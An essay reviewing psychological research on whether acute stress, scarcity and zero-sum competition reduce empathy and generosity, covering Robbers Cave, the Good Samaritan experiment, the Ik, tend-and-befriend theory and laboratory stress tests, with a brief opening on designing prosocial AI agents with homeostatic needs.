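# Do stress, scarcity and competition make people care less, and would the same hold for machines?

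## Kinds of pressure, kinds of caring, and how each is measured

Psychologists have long asked whether pressure makes people kinder or more selfish. One tradition expects a threatened creature to fight or run, while another expects people in danger to seek each other out. The question covers both empathy and prosocial behaviour, meaning action that benefits someone else, usually one in which the person acting gives something up. It now also matters to people who hope to make artificial agents considerate by giving them something to lose. The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio, quoted in Crable (2026), *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, thinks an empathic AI must behave "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself". Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, simulated agents that had to keep up their own energy, and found that they fed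 a partner only when the partner's distress counted as partly their own. But an agent with needs can run short, and if need makes people more selfish, it might do the same to a machine just when others depend on it most. Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, found something similar in a toy agent of the same family, which helped its partner while it burned energy slowly but did not reliably rescue it when it burned energy faster.

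### Stress, scarcity and competition

Acute stress is a short bodily and mental response to a demand that seems to exceed one's resources. A learner about to take a driving test, for example, has a dry mouth and a quick pulse. The learner faces neither scarcity nor competition, because nothing is in short supply and the examiner can pass every candidate. People usually mean something broader when they say they are stressed. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* (Buchanan and Preston, 2014) distinguishes the everyday complaint of having too much to do from the biological response, a hormonal and metabolic reaction to events that a creature can neither predict nor control.

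Scarcity means having less of something than one needs, whether an observer measures the shortfall or the person only feels it. It can occur without acute stress or competition. For example, a pensioner on a small income who learned years ago which bills can wait has no racing heart and no rival, since a neighbour's pension doesn't reduce the pensioner's own. Scarcity can also last for decades, while acute stress ends within an hour or two.

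In zero-sum competition, one side's gain is the other side's loss. The term describes how the outcomes are related and implies nothing about the competitors' state of mind, so two friends playing chess are in zero-sum competition even if they are perfectly relaxed.

Stress, scarcity and competition are easy to confuse. Stress is usually defined as demands exceeding a person's resources, which makes it sound like a kind of poverty, although the resources are things like time, skill and composure. *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour*, an experiment that combined stress with brain imaging, gives a tough job interview as an example. The interview is usually also a contest for a single post, and a candidate who has been out of work for a year is probably short of money. If such candidates were unhelpful in the waiting room, nobody could tell which pressure was responsible. The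 same problem would arise in studying a whole village during a drought.

Scarcity doesn't have to lead to competition, either. A hiker who has a stove but no fuel and another who has fuel but no stove can both eat if they share. Buchanan and Preston point out that animals can kill each other in disputes over resources, but that monkeys and apes groom each other more in crowded conditions.

### Feeling, understanding, concern and help

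A child with a broken wrist is crying in a hospital waiting room. The stranger in the next seat may wince out of affective empathy, or sharing another's feeling. The stranger may also work out that the child fears the needle more than the pain. This is cognitive empathy, which doesn't require sharing the feeling. Empathic concern is feeling for the child and wanting the child to be better off. *(State) empathy* (Heyers, Schrödter and colleagues, 2025), a review of what raises and lowers empathy from moment to moment, uses "compassion" for something close to empathic concern. Fetching a nurse is prosocial behaviour.

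Any of these can occur with little of the others. A confidence trickster reads a victim's loneliness accurately and exploits it. A standing order to a charity helps people the donor has not thought about in months. The onlooker who winces hardest may be the one who leaves the room, because the child's suffering has become the onlooker's own discomfort. Psychologists call that reaction personal distress, and it tends to lead to withdrawal. Heyers and colleagues favour an account in which empathy leads to help through compassion, but not automatically. So an experiment in which stress sharpens the wince gives little evidence about whether the onlooker will fetch the nurse. Stress might even make that less likely, if escape becomes the easier way to feel better.

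Researchers disagree about how independent affective and cognitive empathy are. The two rely partly on different brain circuits, but some theorists argue that understanding an emotion requires feeling a trace of it in one's own body. If they are right, people could share an emotion without understanding it, but understanding it would always involve some sharing. Even then, stress could affect the two by different amounts. In one experiment that Heyers and colleagues review, stress raised affective empathy and left cognitive empathy unchanged. Other experiments in the same review found that people under stress recognized emotions better, showed no change, or shared less of other people's pain.

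Some of that disagreement probably comes from the tests. In the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, participants look at a photograph of a person's eyes and pick one of four descriptions of the person's emotional state. Each question has a right answer, so the test measures a skill, though critics doubt that it measures much more than recognising expressions. To measure affective empathy, researchers may have participants watch someone in pain and rate how unpleasant it is. The Multifaceted Empathy Test uses pictures to measure both how well participants name an emotion and how much they share it. A questionnaire item about how involved someone gets with the characters in a novel measures a stable trait, so ten minutes of stress should hardly change the answer. Heyers and colleagues therefore prefer tasks to questionnaires for measuring empathy at a given moment.

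### The fast and slow parts of the stress response

The body has a fast and a slower response to stress. In the fast response, nerves and adrenal glands release noradrenaline and adrenaline. Heart rate and blood pressure rise within seconds, according to *Assessment of the human response to acute mental stress*, an overview of ways to measure stress. Breathing also quickens, and digestion slows. These effects subside soon after the source of stress has gone.

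The slower part of the stress response starts in the hypothalamus, a region at the base of the brain, which signals to the pituitary gland. The pituitary then signals through the blood to the outer layer of the adrenal glands, which release cortisol. Cortisol frees stored energy. It takes minutes to build up, and *Salivary alpha-amylase over cortisol ratio as a longitudinal indicator of work stress*, a study of teachers, places the peak between 15 and 30 minutes after the stress begins. Because cortisol passes from blood into saliva, researchers can track it without needles.

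Cortisol's effects on the brain also come in two phases. In *The stressed brain of humans and rodents*, Joëls, Karst and Sarabdjitsingh (2018) describe rapid effects that favour emotion, habit and whatever is immediately at hand. After about an hour, delayed effects take over, which work by changing gene activity and favour deliberate control. The researchers describe the early phase as a focus on the "now" and the "self", but they see in it a sharper line between the people one will make sacrifices for and the people one will not, and they warn against reading it as selfishness.

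Timing therefore matters in experiments on stress and generosity. Someone who divides money right after a frightening speech has a pounding heart and rising cortisol. Ninety minutes later, the heart has settled and the delayed effects have taken over. The effects of stress may differ even within the first hour. Bendahan, Goette and colleagues (2016), in *Acute stress alters individual risk taking in a time‐dependent manner*, tested choices immediately after stress and at 20 and 45 minutes from its onset, reasoning that the two parts of the response overlap differently at each point.

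Heart rate, cortisol and a person's own rating of stress often don't match, either. In *Acute social and physical stress interact to influence social behavior*, von Dawans, Trueg and colleagues (2018) had men hold a hand in water at 0 to 4°C. Of the 44 who did so unobserved, only 17 showed a cortisol rise of at least 2 nanomoles per litre, the threshold for a responder. "Stressed" can therefore mean that a participant went through a stressful procedure, felt bad, or had a measurable hormone response, and these are different groups of people.

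### Four games with money

Most experiments on stress and generosity measure prosocial behaviour with small games for real money. In the dictator game, one player divides a sum with another, who has no say. A player who receives 100 units and hands over 30 goes home with 70. The other games are more complicated. The payoffs in the table come from *The Social Dimension of Stress Reactivity* (von Dawans and Heinrichs, 2012), in which male students played these games after a stressful public-speaking and arithmetic task called the Trier Social Stress Test for Groups (TSST-G).

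| Game | What happens | Participant gets | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing | Participant keeps everything | 30 | 0 |
| | Participant shares | 15 | 15 |
| Trust, participant moves first | Participant does not trust | 14 | 14 |
| | Participant trusts, other player returns a share | 30 | 30 |
| | Participant trusts, other player keeps everything | 0 | 60 |
| Punishment | Other player makes a fair offer | 25 | 25 |
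| | Other player makes an unfair offer, participant accepts | 2 | 48 |
| | Other player makes an unfair offer, participant refuses | 0 | 0 |

The sharing game is a dictator game with only two options. Trust is a less clear sign of kindness, because it can earn the player money. A player who cares only about money and does not mind risk should trust whenever the chance of getting a share back is better than 14 in 30, or about 47%. To check whether stress merely made people readier to gamble, von Dawans and Heinrichs added a lottery with no other player, in which a die decided between 52 and 4 units on the risky option and between 27 and 23 on the safe one. Participants also played the trust game as the second mover, who chooses between keeping 60 units and splitting them evenly with a stranger who will never know who made the choice. Returning the share costs 30 units and brings nothing back,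 so this trustworthiness score is arguably a better measure of caring than trust.

Punishment is the hardest of the four to interpret. Refusing the unfair offer costs the participant 2 units and the other player 48. Von Dawans and Heinrichs class the refusal as antisocial, but Buchanan and Preston, discussing a game with the same structure, call it altruistic punishment because the person who refuses pays to penalise unfairness. So a change in punishment under stress could count for or against the idea that stressed people care less, depending on which label you use.

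The games involve very little money. At the 2012 exchange rate, 100 units were worth 2.50 Swiss francs, so sharing cost less than 40 centimes, and each student received a flat fee of 80 francs regardless. Oswald, Dvorak and colleagues (2026) still used all four games in *Tend-and-befriend toward peers, fight-or-flight toward stressors*, with 100 units worth one euro. They consider the games well validated but say the field needs more evidence on whether the same person makes the same choices on another day.

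Most of the games require little effort. Ticking a box to give away 15 units is much easier than spending an evening helping a colleague finish a report. *Acute stress reduces effortful prosocial behaviour* raises this objection, and in its experiment men had to squeeze a hand grip to earn money for themselves or for someone else. The paper also points out that if stressed players give less in a dictator game, the game alone cannot show whether they care less about the other person or find money more attractive.

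The other player is also out of sight and in no trouble. Buchanan and Preston think this matters a great deal, because in their theory stress promotes helping when the need is plain and the helper knows what to do, as when someone pulls a stranger off a subway track. The games are a poor test of this, since the other player is an anonymous student who might end up with 37 centimes less. They are much better suited to showing how stress affects fairness between strangers when little is at stake.

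### Comparing results across studies

Experimenters use different games, currencies and scales, so a difference of eight tokens in one study cannot be compared directly with a difference of half a point in another. The common remedy is the standardized mean difference (SMD), which is the gap between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation is roughly how far a typical person's score lies from the group's average.

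In the dictator game from *Social Value Orientation Moderated the Effect of Acute Stress*, a study with 81 participants, stressed players gave 37.46 tokens on average and unstressed players gave 29.41. The standard deviations were 16.84 and 18.62, which combine to about 17.7. Dividing the difference of 8.05 tokens by 17.7 gives a standardized mean difference (SMD) of about 0.45. If giving follows a bell curve, the average stressed player was more generous than about two thirds of the unstressed players. The difference is noticeable, but the two groups overlap heavily. The estimate is also uncertain because the sample is small, with a rough 95% interval from barely above zero to about 0.9.

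A positive SMD means that the stressed group gave more. *Does stress make us more—or less—prosocial?* (Nitschke, Forbes and Lamm, 2022) pooled 23 studies of economic games and found an SMD of −0.06 for prosocial behaviour. In the dictator game just described, that would amount to stressed players giving about one token less. A pooled figure this close to zero could mean that stress does almost nothing to generosity, or that it makes some people more generous and others less so, in amounts that cancel out. To tell these apart, researchers look for moderators, which are conditions that change the size or direction of an effect, such as whether the money goes to a person or to a charity.

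## Before 2000: fight-or-flight, rival groups and famine

Before 2000, most psychologists expected pressure to make people less caring, and few would have predicted an average effect close to zero. They could cite the fight-or-flight response, a summer camp where a tournament set well-adjusted boys against each other, theology students who hurried past a man slumped in a doorway, and an anthropologist's account of a hungry people who snatched food from their own relatives. The famous versions of all four tend to omit details that count against this conclusion.

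### Cannon and the body's emergency response

Walter Cannon, a physiologist at Harvard, studied how fear and anger change an animal's body. In *Bodily Changes in Pain, Hunger, Fear and Rage* (1915), he treated these states as primitive experiences that humans share with the lower animals, and explained the bodily changes by their usefulness. An animal that meets a predator will soon have to fight or run, and both take hard muscular work. The fast part of the stress response, which became famous as "fight or flight", prepares the body for that work by releasing sugar into the blood and moving blood from the gut to the muscles.

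The theory is about how the body uses energy. It explains why fear and rage produce much the same bodily state even though they feel so different, because in both cases the animal is about to exert itself. But rescue takes exertion too. A father who runs into a burning house to fetch a child needs blood in his muscles as much as a neighbour who runs away from it, and an observer could not tell from pulse alone whether someone was running to help or to escape.

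Fight-or-flight also describes only how an animal responds to a threat, not how it treats a companion. Much of the early evidence came from laboratory animals, such as cats with a dog barking at them, and those cats had nobody to help. The idea that threatened people stop caring about others is therefore an addition to Cannon's physiology. The idea is natural, since someone fighting for survival presumably has little attention to spare, but it needs its own evidence. Psychologists seldom asked for that evidence until the tend-and-befriend theory appeared in 2000. According to that theory, threatened people also protect their young and seek company.

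### The Robbers Cave camp

The best-known evidence on competition comes from a boys' camp in Robbers Cave State Park, Oklahoma, in the summer of 1954. Muzafer Sherif, a Turkish-born social psychologist, had wanted since 1948 to model conflict between nations on a small scale and learn how to end it, according to Bazar's history, *Journey to Robbers Cave*. The history draws on Sherif's letters, photographs and camp flags.

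In *Intergroup Conflict and Cooperation*, Sherif, Harvey and colleagues (1954) studied 22 boys of about 11. The boys were healthy, did well at school and came from settled Protestant families. None had met before, so neither an unhappy home nor an old grudge could explain what followed. The researchers, who posed as staff, had divided the boys into two groups in advance and at first kept them apart. The groups, which became the Rattlers and the Eagles, each swam, hiked and cooked together until they had a leader, a flag, a name and customs of their own. Two homesick Eagles went home, which left 11 Rattlers and 9 Eagles.

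The staff then announced a tournament of baseball, tug-of-war, touch football, tent pitching and other events. The group with the higher total would win a trophy, and each of its members would get a medal and a four-bladed knife. The competition was zero-sum, since only one group could win the knives. The staff partly rigged it by using the cabin inspections and skits, which they scored themselves, to keep the totals close. They also made sure that the Eagles, the smaller group, won the final treasure hunt and with it the tournament, because they feared that the group would fall apart if it lost.

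The groups traded insults at the first baseball game, but for two days the winners still gave three cheers for the losers. After losing the first tug-of-war, the Eagles burned the Rattlers' flag. The next morning the staff sent the Rattlers to the ball field first so that they would find its remains. Fist fights followed, and then raids on each other's cabins. Before the tournament, an Eagle named Myers had said that perhaps the two groups could make friends, but the next day he was the first to call a Rattler "Dirty Shirt".

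Sherif and colleagues measured the hostility after the tournament so that they would not have to rely on observers' impressions alone. They asked each boy privately to name his friends from the whole camp, and about 93% of the choices in both groups went to the boy's own side. They also asked the boys how many members of each group were brave, tough, friendly, sneaky, "smart alecks" or "stinkers", words the boys had been using themselves. The Rattlers' ratings of the Eagles were 53% unfavourable, and the Eagles' ratings of the Rattlers were 77% unfavourable. Almost every rating of a boy's own group was favourable.

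In the remaining test, the boys had a minute to pick up beans and drop them through a narrow opening into a bag. A projector then showed what was supposedly each boy's haul for five seconds, and everyone wrote down an estimate. The screen always showed 35 beans. The Rattlers credited their own members with about 3 beans too many on average and the Eagles with slightly too few. The Eagles overestimated both groups, their own by nearly 12 beans and the Rattlers by fewer than 5. Both groups therefore favoured their own members even when estimating a number, a judgement with no obvious connection to liking.

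### What reduced the hostility

Bringing the groups together for pleasant activities didn't help. Sherif and colleagues arranged seven such occasions, including meals, films and an outing to let off firecrackers, but the boys used them to jeer at each other, and two of the meals ended in food fights.

The staff then created problems that neither group could solve alone. They shut off the camp's water and piled boulders on the valve, so that thirsty boys from both groups had to find the fault. A film cost more than either group could pay. A truck that was supposed to fetch food would not start, and the boys pulled it with a rope. Sherif called these superordinate goals, which both groups badly want and can reach only together. They did not work at once. Bazar notes that the boys shared tools at the water tank but were hostile again at the next meal. Over several tasks, though, the measures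 improved considerably.

| What Sherif and colleagues measured | Rattlers, after tournament | Rattlers, after shared tasks | Eagles, after tournament | Eagles, after shared tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendship choices that went to the other group | 6% | 36% | 7% | 23% |
| Choices of most disliked boys that went to the other group | 75% | 15% | 95% | 47% |
| Ratings of the other group in the harshest category | 21% | 1.5% | 37% | 6% |

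These are measures of liking and opinion. Nobody at the camp tested empathy, and the closest thing to a test of generosity was unplanned. At a refreshment stop on the way home, the Rattlers spent the five dollars they had won in the bean contest on malted milks for all 20 boys. Observers asked several Rattlers, who knew the money would have bought everything they wanted if they had kept it for themselves.

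During the competition, the boys became more loyal to their own group even as they called the other group stinkers. Mason, who led the Eagles, had accused several of them of cowardice during a raid, but he hid this from the staff and described every one of them as a hero. Defeat sometimes set off quarrels inside a group, but these soon passed. The pattern is closer to parochialism, or favouring one's own group over outsiders, than to a general loss of concern. Sherif and colleagues similarly concluded that kindness within a group does not automatically extend to people outside it.

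The water problem also counts against the idea that shortage makes people selfish. The boys had plenty to eat and drink when they fought over knives that only one side could win, and they cooperated when they were thirsty. How the shortage linked the two groups' interests seems to have mattered more than the shortage itself.

### The other two camps

Robbers Cave was the last of three camps and the only one that went as planned. At the 1949 camp in Connecticut, a tournament produced hostility that the researchers could not end. They tried uniting the boys against an outside softball team, but according to Bazar this brought only a temporary peace. Sherif, however, describes the common enemy as effective in *Superordinate Goals in the Reduction of Intergroup Conflict*, but rejects the method because it moves the conflict somewhere else.

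The 1953 camp, in New York State, is the more serious problem. Rivalry never fully developed there. Sherif and colleagues say only that the friction "was attributed to the camp administration" and that they had to stop. According to Bazar, the boys worked out that the adults had set up the situation, and Sherif ended the study before the conflict stage was complete. He later blamed the failure on "unfavorable conditions" and errors of judgement. In 1995 Frances Cherry, a historian of psychology, drew attention to the original explanation in his footnotes. In his summary of the research programme, Sherif mentions the 1953 camp but draws his conclusions from the other two.

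The two explanations fit together. A boy will be angry with whoever he thinks is to blame, whether that is the other group for wronging him or a counsellor for stirring up trouble. If so, a contest turns people against each other only when they blame each other for it, and the staff at Robbers Cave worked hard to make sure that the boys did. Friendships made before the boys were split up do not seem enough to explain the 1953 result, because the staff had also let the boys make friends first in 1949, and those boys fought anyway.

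The study also had no comparison camp where two groups spent the same weeks side by side without a tournament. The Rattlers were already talking of a "Keep Off" sign for "their" ball field before they met the Eagles, so some of the hostility may have come simply from belonging to a group, although they already knew that a contest was likely and had asked for one. Since the contact sessions came before the shared tasks, some of the later goodwill may be due to time passing. The boys also had no say in the research. Their parents knew that the camp was for research but not that the staff would provoke conflict, and the boys learned the truth only when the writer Gina Perry traced them more than half a century later.

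A 1951 doctoral study by R. Avigdor, which Sherif and colleagues describe, gives some support to Sherif's main claim. Clubs of ten-year-old girls worked in pairs to put on plays and earn money for club jackets. While two clubs were cooperating, each rated the other favourably. The ratings turned unfavourable when one club fell behind and its members were such a nuisance at a rehearsal that the other club threw them out. The participants were girls rather than boys and weren't competing to win knives, so the finding doesn't depend on the particulars of one camp. It also suggests that hostility can arise from frustration as well as from a formal contest.

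### Expecting to compete

John Lanzetta and Basil Englis studied what a competitor feels when a rival is hurt, which the camps could not show. In the laboratory experiment reported in *Expectations of Cooperation and Competition and Their Effects on Observers' Vicarious Emotional Responses* (1989), they led some participants to expect to cooperate with another person and others to expect to compete. The participants then watched that person's face show pleasure or distress while the experimenters recorded the participants' heart rate, sweating and facial muscle activity.

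People who expected to cooperate tended to share the feeling they saw. For those who expected to compete, the other person's pleasure was unpleasant and the distress was not, a reversal psychologists call counter-empathy. A counter-empathic competitor still follows the other person's feelings but reacts to them in the opposite way, whereas an indifferent one would not react at all.

Expecting to compete was enough to cause the reversal, without insults, burned flags or any history between the two people. That makes the experiment stronger evidence than the camps that competition itself changes affective empathy. But it tested only a moment's feeling towards one opponent and gave no one the chance to help, so it can't show whether a competitor who enjoys a rival's grimace would also refuse to help that rival. Later research on rivalry addresses that question.

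### Seminarians in a hurry

In *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) measured whether people helped. They based their design on the parable of the Good Samaritan, in which a priest and a Levite pass a wounded man on the road and a Samaritan stops. They imagined the priest and the Levite as busy public men with appointments to keep, and wondered whether the two men hadn't stopped for that reason.

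Their participants were students at Princeton Theological Seminary, who came one at a time to record a short talk. Some were to speak on the parable and others on careers for seminary graduates. An assistant then sent each student to another building. He told some that they were already late, others to go right over, and the rest that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a shabbily dressed man slumped in a doorway with his eyes closed, who coughed twice and groaned. The man worked for the experimenters and rated what each student did without knowing which instructions the student had received.

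Of the 40 students in the analysis, 63% helped in the low-hurry condition, 45% in the middle one and 10% in the high-hurry condition. Students counted as helping if they stopped or told someone indoors about the man. The topic of the talk made no statistically significant difference, and a few students on their way to speak about the Good Samaritan stepped over the man.

The study was small. The percentages correspond to 5 students out of 8, 10 out of 22 and 1 out of 10, so one more helper among the hurried students would have doubled their rate. The small sample also makes the result for the talk uncertain. Among students with the parable in mind, 53% helped, compared with 29% of the others, and a gap of that size might well have been significant with more people. The study is therefore better evidence that hurry affects helping than that moral reflection has no effect.

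Darley and Batson's experiment also doesn't show that hurried people stop caring. Almost all the hurried students said afterwards that the man might have needed help, but some had noticed him without realizing this as they walked past. Others arrived looking anxious and upset, which suggests they were not indifferent. Darley and Batson point out that these students were rushing because somebody was waiting for them. They had to choose between helping the man and helping the experimenter, who had asked first. Darley and Batson write that "conflict, rather than callousness" can explain why they kept going.

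The experimenters didn't measure heart rate or hormones, so nobody knows how stressed the students were. The students were short of time, and the experimenters deliberately left it unclear what was wrong with the man, who might have been drunk. The situation was very different from the plain emergencies in which Buchanan and Preston expect stress to promote helping.

A few of the students who stopped insisted on taking the man for coffee or telling him about the strength to be found in Christ, even after he told them that he had taken his medicine and only needed to rest. He grew worried that the next participant would arrive. Students with strongly orthodox beliefs were more likely to help like this. These helpers were willing to give up their time, but were not very good at working out what the man wanted. They would have scored as high as anyone in a study that recorded only whether people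 stopped.

### The Ik

Colin Turnbull's *The Mountain People* (1972) seemed to show that scarcity can make a whole society care less. Turnbull, an anthropologist, had lived in the mid-1960s among the Ik, who forage and grow crops in the mountains of northern Uganda. He wrote that they abandoned children, mistreated the old and grabbed food from their own relatives, and that mothers turned their children out at the age of three to fend for themselves. He called the Ik "the loveless people" and concluded that long scarcity had given them a culture of selfishness. He recommended that soldiers round them up and scatter them, separating families, so that the culture would die out.

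Cathryn Townsend, another anthropologist, spent all of 2016 and parts of the next two years with the Ik, and found them friendly and generous. She set out the case against Turnbull with Athena Aktipis and Lee Cronk in Anthropology News in 2021. The Ik have a common saying that it is good to share. A hungry person who comes across a neighbour eating may take some of the food without asking, which an outsider who didn't know the rule could easily mistake for snatching. Many Ik also believe in earth spirits, the *kijawika*, who reward generous people and punish selfish ones.

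The researchers also used a giving game much like the dictator game. Ik players gave an anonymous stranger about as much, on average, as people in other societies did. When the experimenters said that the recipient was needy and reminded players of the spirits, giving rose far above the usual level. Because the experimenters made both changes at once, we can't tell how much of the increase came from sympathy and how much from the thought of being watched. Either way, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Ik culture has taught people not to give.

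On this account, Turnbull underestimated the famine. He arrived during an unusually severe drought, and the Ik had also lost their best hunting grounds to a national park. He mistook the behaviour of starving people for their customs. The newer fieldwork can't show whether he described that behaviour accurately, because nobody can now observe the Ik of the 1960s. But it does undermine his explanation, because a culture of selfishness that hardship had made permanent should still have been there in 2016, when the Ik were still poor.

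Starvation can produce much of this without a cultural cause. At the University of Minnesota during the Second World War, 36 conscientious objectors lived on a semi-starvation diet for six months, followed by 12 weeks of rehabilitation. They lost more than a quarter of their body weight and became apathetic, quarrelsome and withdrawn. They thought constantly about food and felt hatred for other people, some of it irrational. The hatred is somewhat surprising in men who had refused on principle to fight.

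Even famine doesn't seem to make people care less immediately. The anthropologist Robert Dirks compared historical and ethnographic accounts of food shortage and found a fairly regular sequence, which the Anthropology News article summarises. At first people are alarmed and active, and may share more than usual. If a severe famine continues, their bodies slow down, social life shrinks, and they put their remaining energy into finding food. Observers could therefore give opposite accounts of the same village depending on when they visited.

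Decades before Turnbull, the anthropologist E. E. Evans-Pritchard, who studied the Nuer of East Africa, wrote that "It is scarcity not sufficiency that makes people generous", because everybody who gives is insured against going hungry later. Present-day Ik also report sharing more when times are hard. Such insurance works as long as misfortune strikes households at different times, but it fails when everyone is starving at once, because nobody has anything to give. It failed among the Maasai of East Africa in the late nineteenth century, when drought and epidemics among people and cattle led to starvation and war. When conditions improved, the Maasai went back to helping each other replace lost animals.

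## 2000 to 2012: the tend-and-befriend theory and its first direct test

The campers at Robbers Cave were boys, and the volunteers who starved in Minnesota were men. Laboratory studies of the body's response to stress also used mostly male participants. Before 1995, only about 17% were women, according to Taylor, Klein and colleagues (2000), in *Biobehavioral Responses to Stress in Females*. Shelley Taylor, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, and her colleagues argued that this imbalance had led researchers to overlook a second response to danger, which they called tend-and-befriend. In 2012, von Dawans and Heinrichs published what they believed was the first experiment on whether people treat others better or worse immediately after social stress, though all the people they stressed were men.

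### A theory about women

The theory began in 1998, when Taylor's lab group went to a talk by a well-known researcher on animal stress, who remarked that "we shocked the animals and, of course, they all attacked each other". In *Tend and Befriend Theory*, a later handbook chapter, Taylor recalls that this struck the group as quite unlike people, who are more likely to help or comfort each other when they face an immediate threat.

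Taylor and colleagues found 200 experiments on acute stress since 1985, with 14,548 participants, of whom 34% were female. Most of the rats studied were male too. Researchers tended to leave females out because their hormones vary over the reproductive cycle, which made the results hard to interpret. Taylor's group suspected that the results were also confusing because females might not mainly fight or flee.

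Research on seeking company, by contrast, mostly tested women. Stanley Schachter, who ran the classic experiments on it in the 1950s, said he had not found the effect in men and afterwards tested only women. Most later researchers did the same. Psychologists therefore knew a lot about men's stress hormones and about women's wish for company, but had seldom studied both in the same people.

Taylor and colleagues then reasoned from natural selection. A mother who attacks a leopard may die and leave her infant unprotected. If she runs, she has to abandon the infant or carry it, which slows her down. In species whose young stay helpless for a long time, selection should therefore have favoured females whose response to danger protected their young as well as themselves. Female deer and antelope do flee, which fits the argument because their young can run within hours of birth.

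Taylor acknowledges that evolutionary stories like this are easy to make up after the fact. Her group kept a claim about behaviour only if they found biological evidence for it, and a claim about biology only if they found matching behaviour, so they dropped several promising ideas. The rule was looser than it sounds because the biological evidence could come from voles and the behavioural evidence from women.

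Tending means protecting and calming one's young, for example by getting them out of the way and keeping them quiet. Befriending means building and maintaining a network of others who will help in a crisis. Female gelada baboons, for instance, may spend up to a fifth of their time grooming, and a female's grooming partners come to her aid when the male of the group threatens her. Taylor and colleagues think befriending grew out of the same biological system as tending.

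Only tending is clearly a way of caring for others, and it is directed at the animal's own offspring. Befriending is partly a way of getting help. A woman who phones her sister after a terrible day is befriending, even if the sister does all the comforting. So the theory could be right that stress makes people seek company and still leave open whether it makes them more generous, especially to strangers.

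The best human evidence for tending came from Rena Repetti's studies of working parents. Children reported more love and care from their mothers on the days their mothers had been most stressed at work. Fathers tended to be quarrelsome at home after conflicts at work, and withdrew after other kinds of stressful days. But mothers who were stressed all the time were also somewhat more likely to withdraw on especially bad days.

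For befriending, Taylor and colleagues relied on a review of 26 studies of how men and women cope. Women sought or used support from others more than men did in 25 of them, and the other showed no difference. The direction is very consistent, but counting studies doesn't show how large the difference is. In the handbook chapter, Taylor calls it robust but "relatively modest in size". But when women could wait for a stressful experience either alone or with a man they didn't know, they chose to wait alone.

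### Oxytocin, opioids and the evidence from animals

Taylor and colleagues accept that men's and women's bodies first respond to a threat in much the same way, with the fast and slow reactions that Cannon and his successors described. They think the sexes differ in how the body then restrains these reactions. Under stress, both sexes also release oxytocin, a hormone best known for its role in birth and breastfeeding. It calms a frightened animal and draws it towards others, and friendly contact then leads to more oxytocin. Oestrogen strengthens these effects, while male hormones such as testosterone hold back the release of oxytocin. In their theory, the body's own opioids, which resemble morphine, help by encouraging contact between mothers and infants and between companions.

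Most of this evidence came from animals. Rats that received oxytocin had lower blood pressure and stress hormones, and spent more time in contact with other rats. Oxytocin in the brain set off maternal behaviour in ewes. The findings on oestrogen and male hormones came largely from rodents. Rhesus monkeys that received naloxone, a drug that blocks opioids, groomed and protected their infants less.

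The evidence from humans was weaker. Breastfeeding women, who have high oxytocin, described themselves as calmer and more sociable than other women of the same age, and in another study they had smaller hormonal responses to stress. But nursing mothers differ from other women in many other ways. An experiment with naltrexone, another opioid blocker, is more convincing. Compared with men who took it, women who took it spent more time alone and less with friends, and enjoyed company less. But the experiment covered everyday social life and didn't test what women do under stress.

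The theory may also fit rats better than primates. Female rats show fewer signs of fear than males, as expected if a calming hormone works better in females, but in humans and other primates, females may show more. Taylor and colleagues admitted that combining evidence from rats, monkeys and people took "considerable leaps". They called the roles of oxytocin and opioids credible hypotheses, and said that neither was necessary or sufficient for the behaviour.

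Later measurements complicated the theory further. In a study that Taylor describes in the chapter, women had more oxytocin in their blood if they had lost touch with their mother or best friend, or had an unsupportive husband. Taylor's group came to think of oxytocin partly as a signal, a bit like hunger, that prompts a lonely person to look for company and then helps to calm them if the company is kind. This is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test with a blood sample, because a high reading could come from a contented nursing mother or a lonely wife.

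### The argument about men

In 2002 the psychologist David Geary and the anthropologist Mark Flinn proposed extending the theory to men, based on two unusual features of human males. Unlike most male mammals, human fathers often feed and protect their young, so a man who ran away or got himself killed put his children at risk too. Men also form coalitions and depend on them when another group attacks. A man who joins his neighbours to hold off raiders is both befriending and tending, since the coalition protects his family. This version of the theory suggests that threatened men will be kinder to allies but not to everyone, which is roughly how the Rattlers and Eagles behaved.

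Taylor, Gruenewald and colleagues (2002), in *Sex differences in biobehavioral responses to threat*, called the extension "premature and potentially flawed". They granted that men's behaviour under stress may sometimes be social, but objected on biological and behavioural grounds. They had already argued in their original article that male hormones seemed to work against oxytocin, and that the groups men form under threat tend to be large, organised around rank or a task, and often meant for fighting.

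Part of this disagreement is about what "befriending" means. Men obviously do it if a war band counts. There was much less evidence that they do it under stress if it has to involve comfort and confiding, but researchers since Schachter had hardly looked for any.

Taylor's position softened over time. She had already allowed in the 2000 article that parts of the model might apply to men in some conditions. *Tend and Befriend*, her short 2006 paper, describes tending and befriending as human responses, and in the handbook chapter she writes that they are not exclusive to women. Sex may not be the best predictor of these responses. Hlay, Johnson and Levy (2022), in *Attachment Security Predicts Tend-and-Befriend Behaviors*, followed up an earlier finding that how secure people feel in close relationships predicts them better than sex does.

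### The stress test, minute by minute

The standard way to stress people in a laboratory, the Trier Social Stress Test, takes one person at a time, so it is slow, and awkward for experiments in which several people interact. *The Trier Social Stress Test for Groups (TSST-G)* (von Dawans, Kirschbaum and Heinrichs, 2011) presents a version for six people at once.

The participants have 10 minutes to prepare a speech applying for a job of their choice. They can make notes but may not use them later. They then go into another room and stand in a row, with partitions between them, facing two video cameras and a man and a woman in white coats. The experimenters have introduced the pair as experts on non-verbal behaviour and trained them to show no reaction to anything.

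The jury calls on the participants in random order, and each speaks for 2 minutes. If a participant stops early, the jury tells him he has time left and should go on. If he stops again, the jury stays silent for 20 seconds and then asks prepared questions.

After 12 minutes of speeches, the jury moves on to 8 minutes of mental arithmetic. Each participant has to keep subtracting 16 from his own starting number, such as 4878, and has to start again after any mistake. The jury keeps coming back to each person, for about 80 seconds in total, so nobody can relax after his turn.

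Participants in the control condition also stand, separated by partitions, and talk and work with numbers, but nobody judges them. All six read a popular science text aloud at the same time in low voices for 12 minutes, then count upwards in steps of 3, 5, 10 or 20 for 8 minutes. Two people are in the room, but they don't wear white coats, watch the participants or interrupt them, and there are no cameras. A difference between the two conditions should come from being judged and from having no control over what happens.

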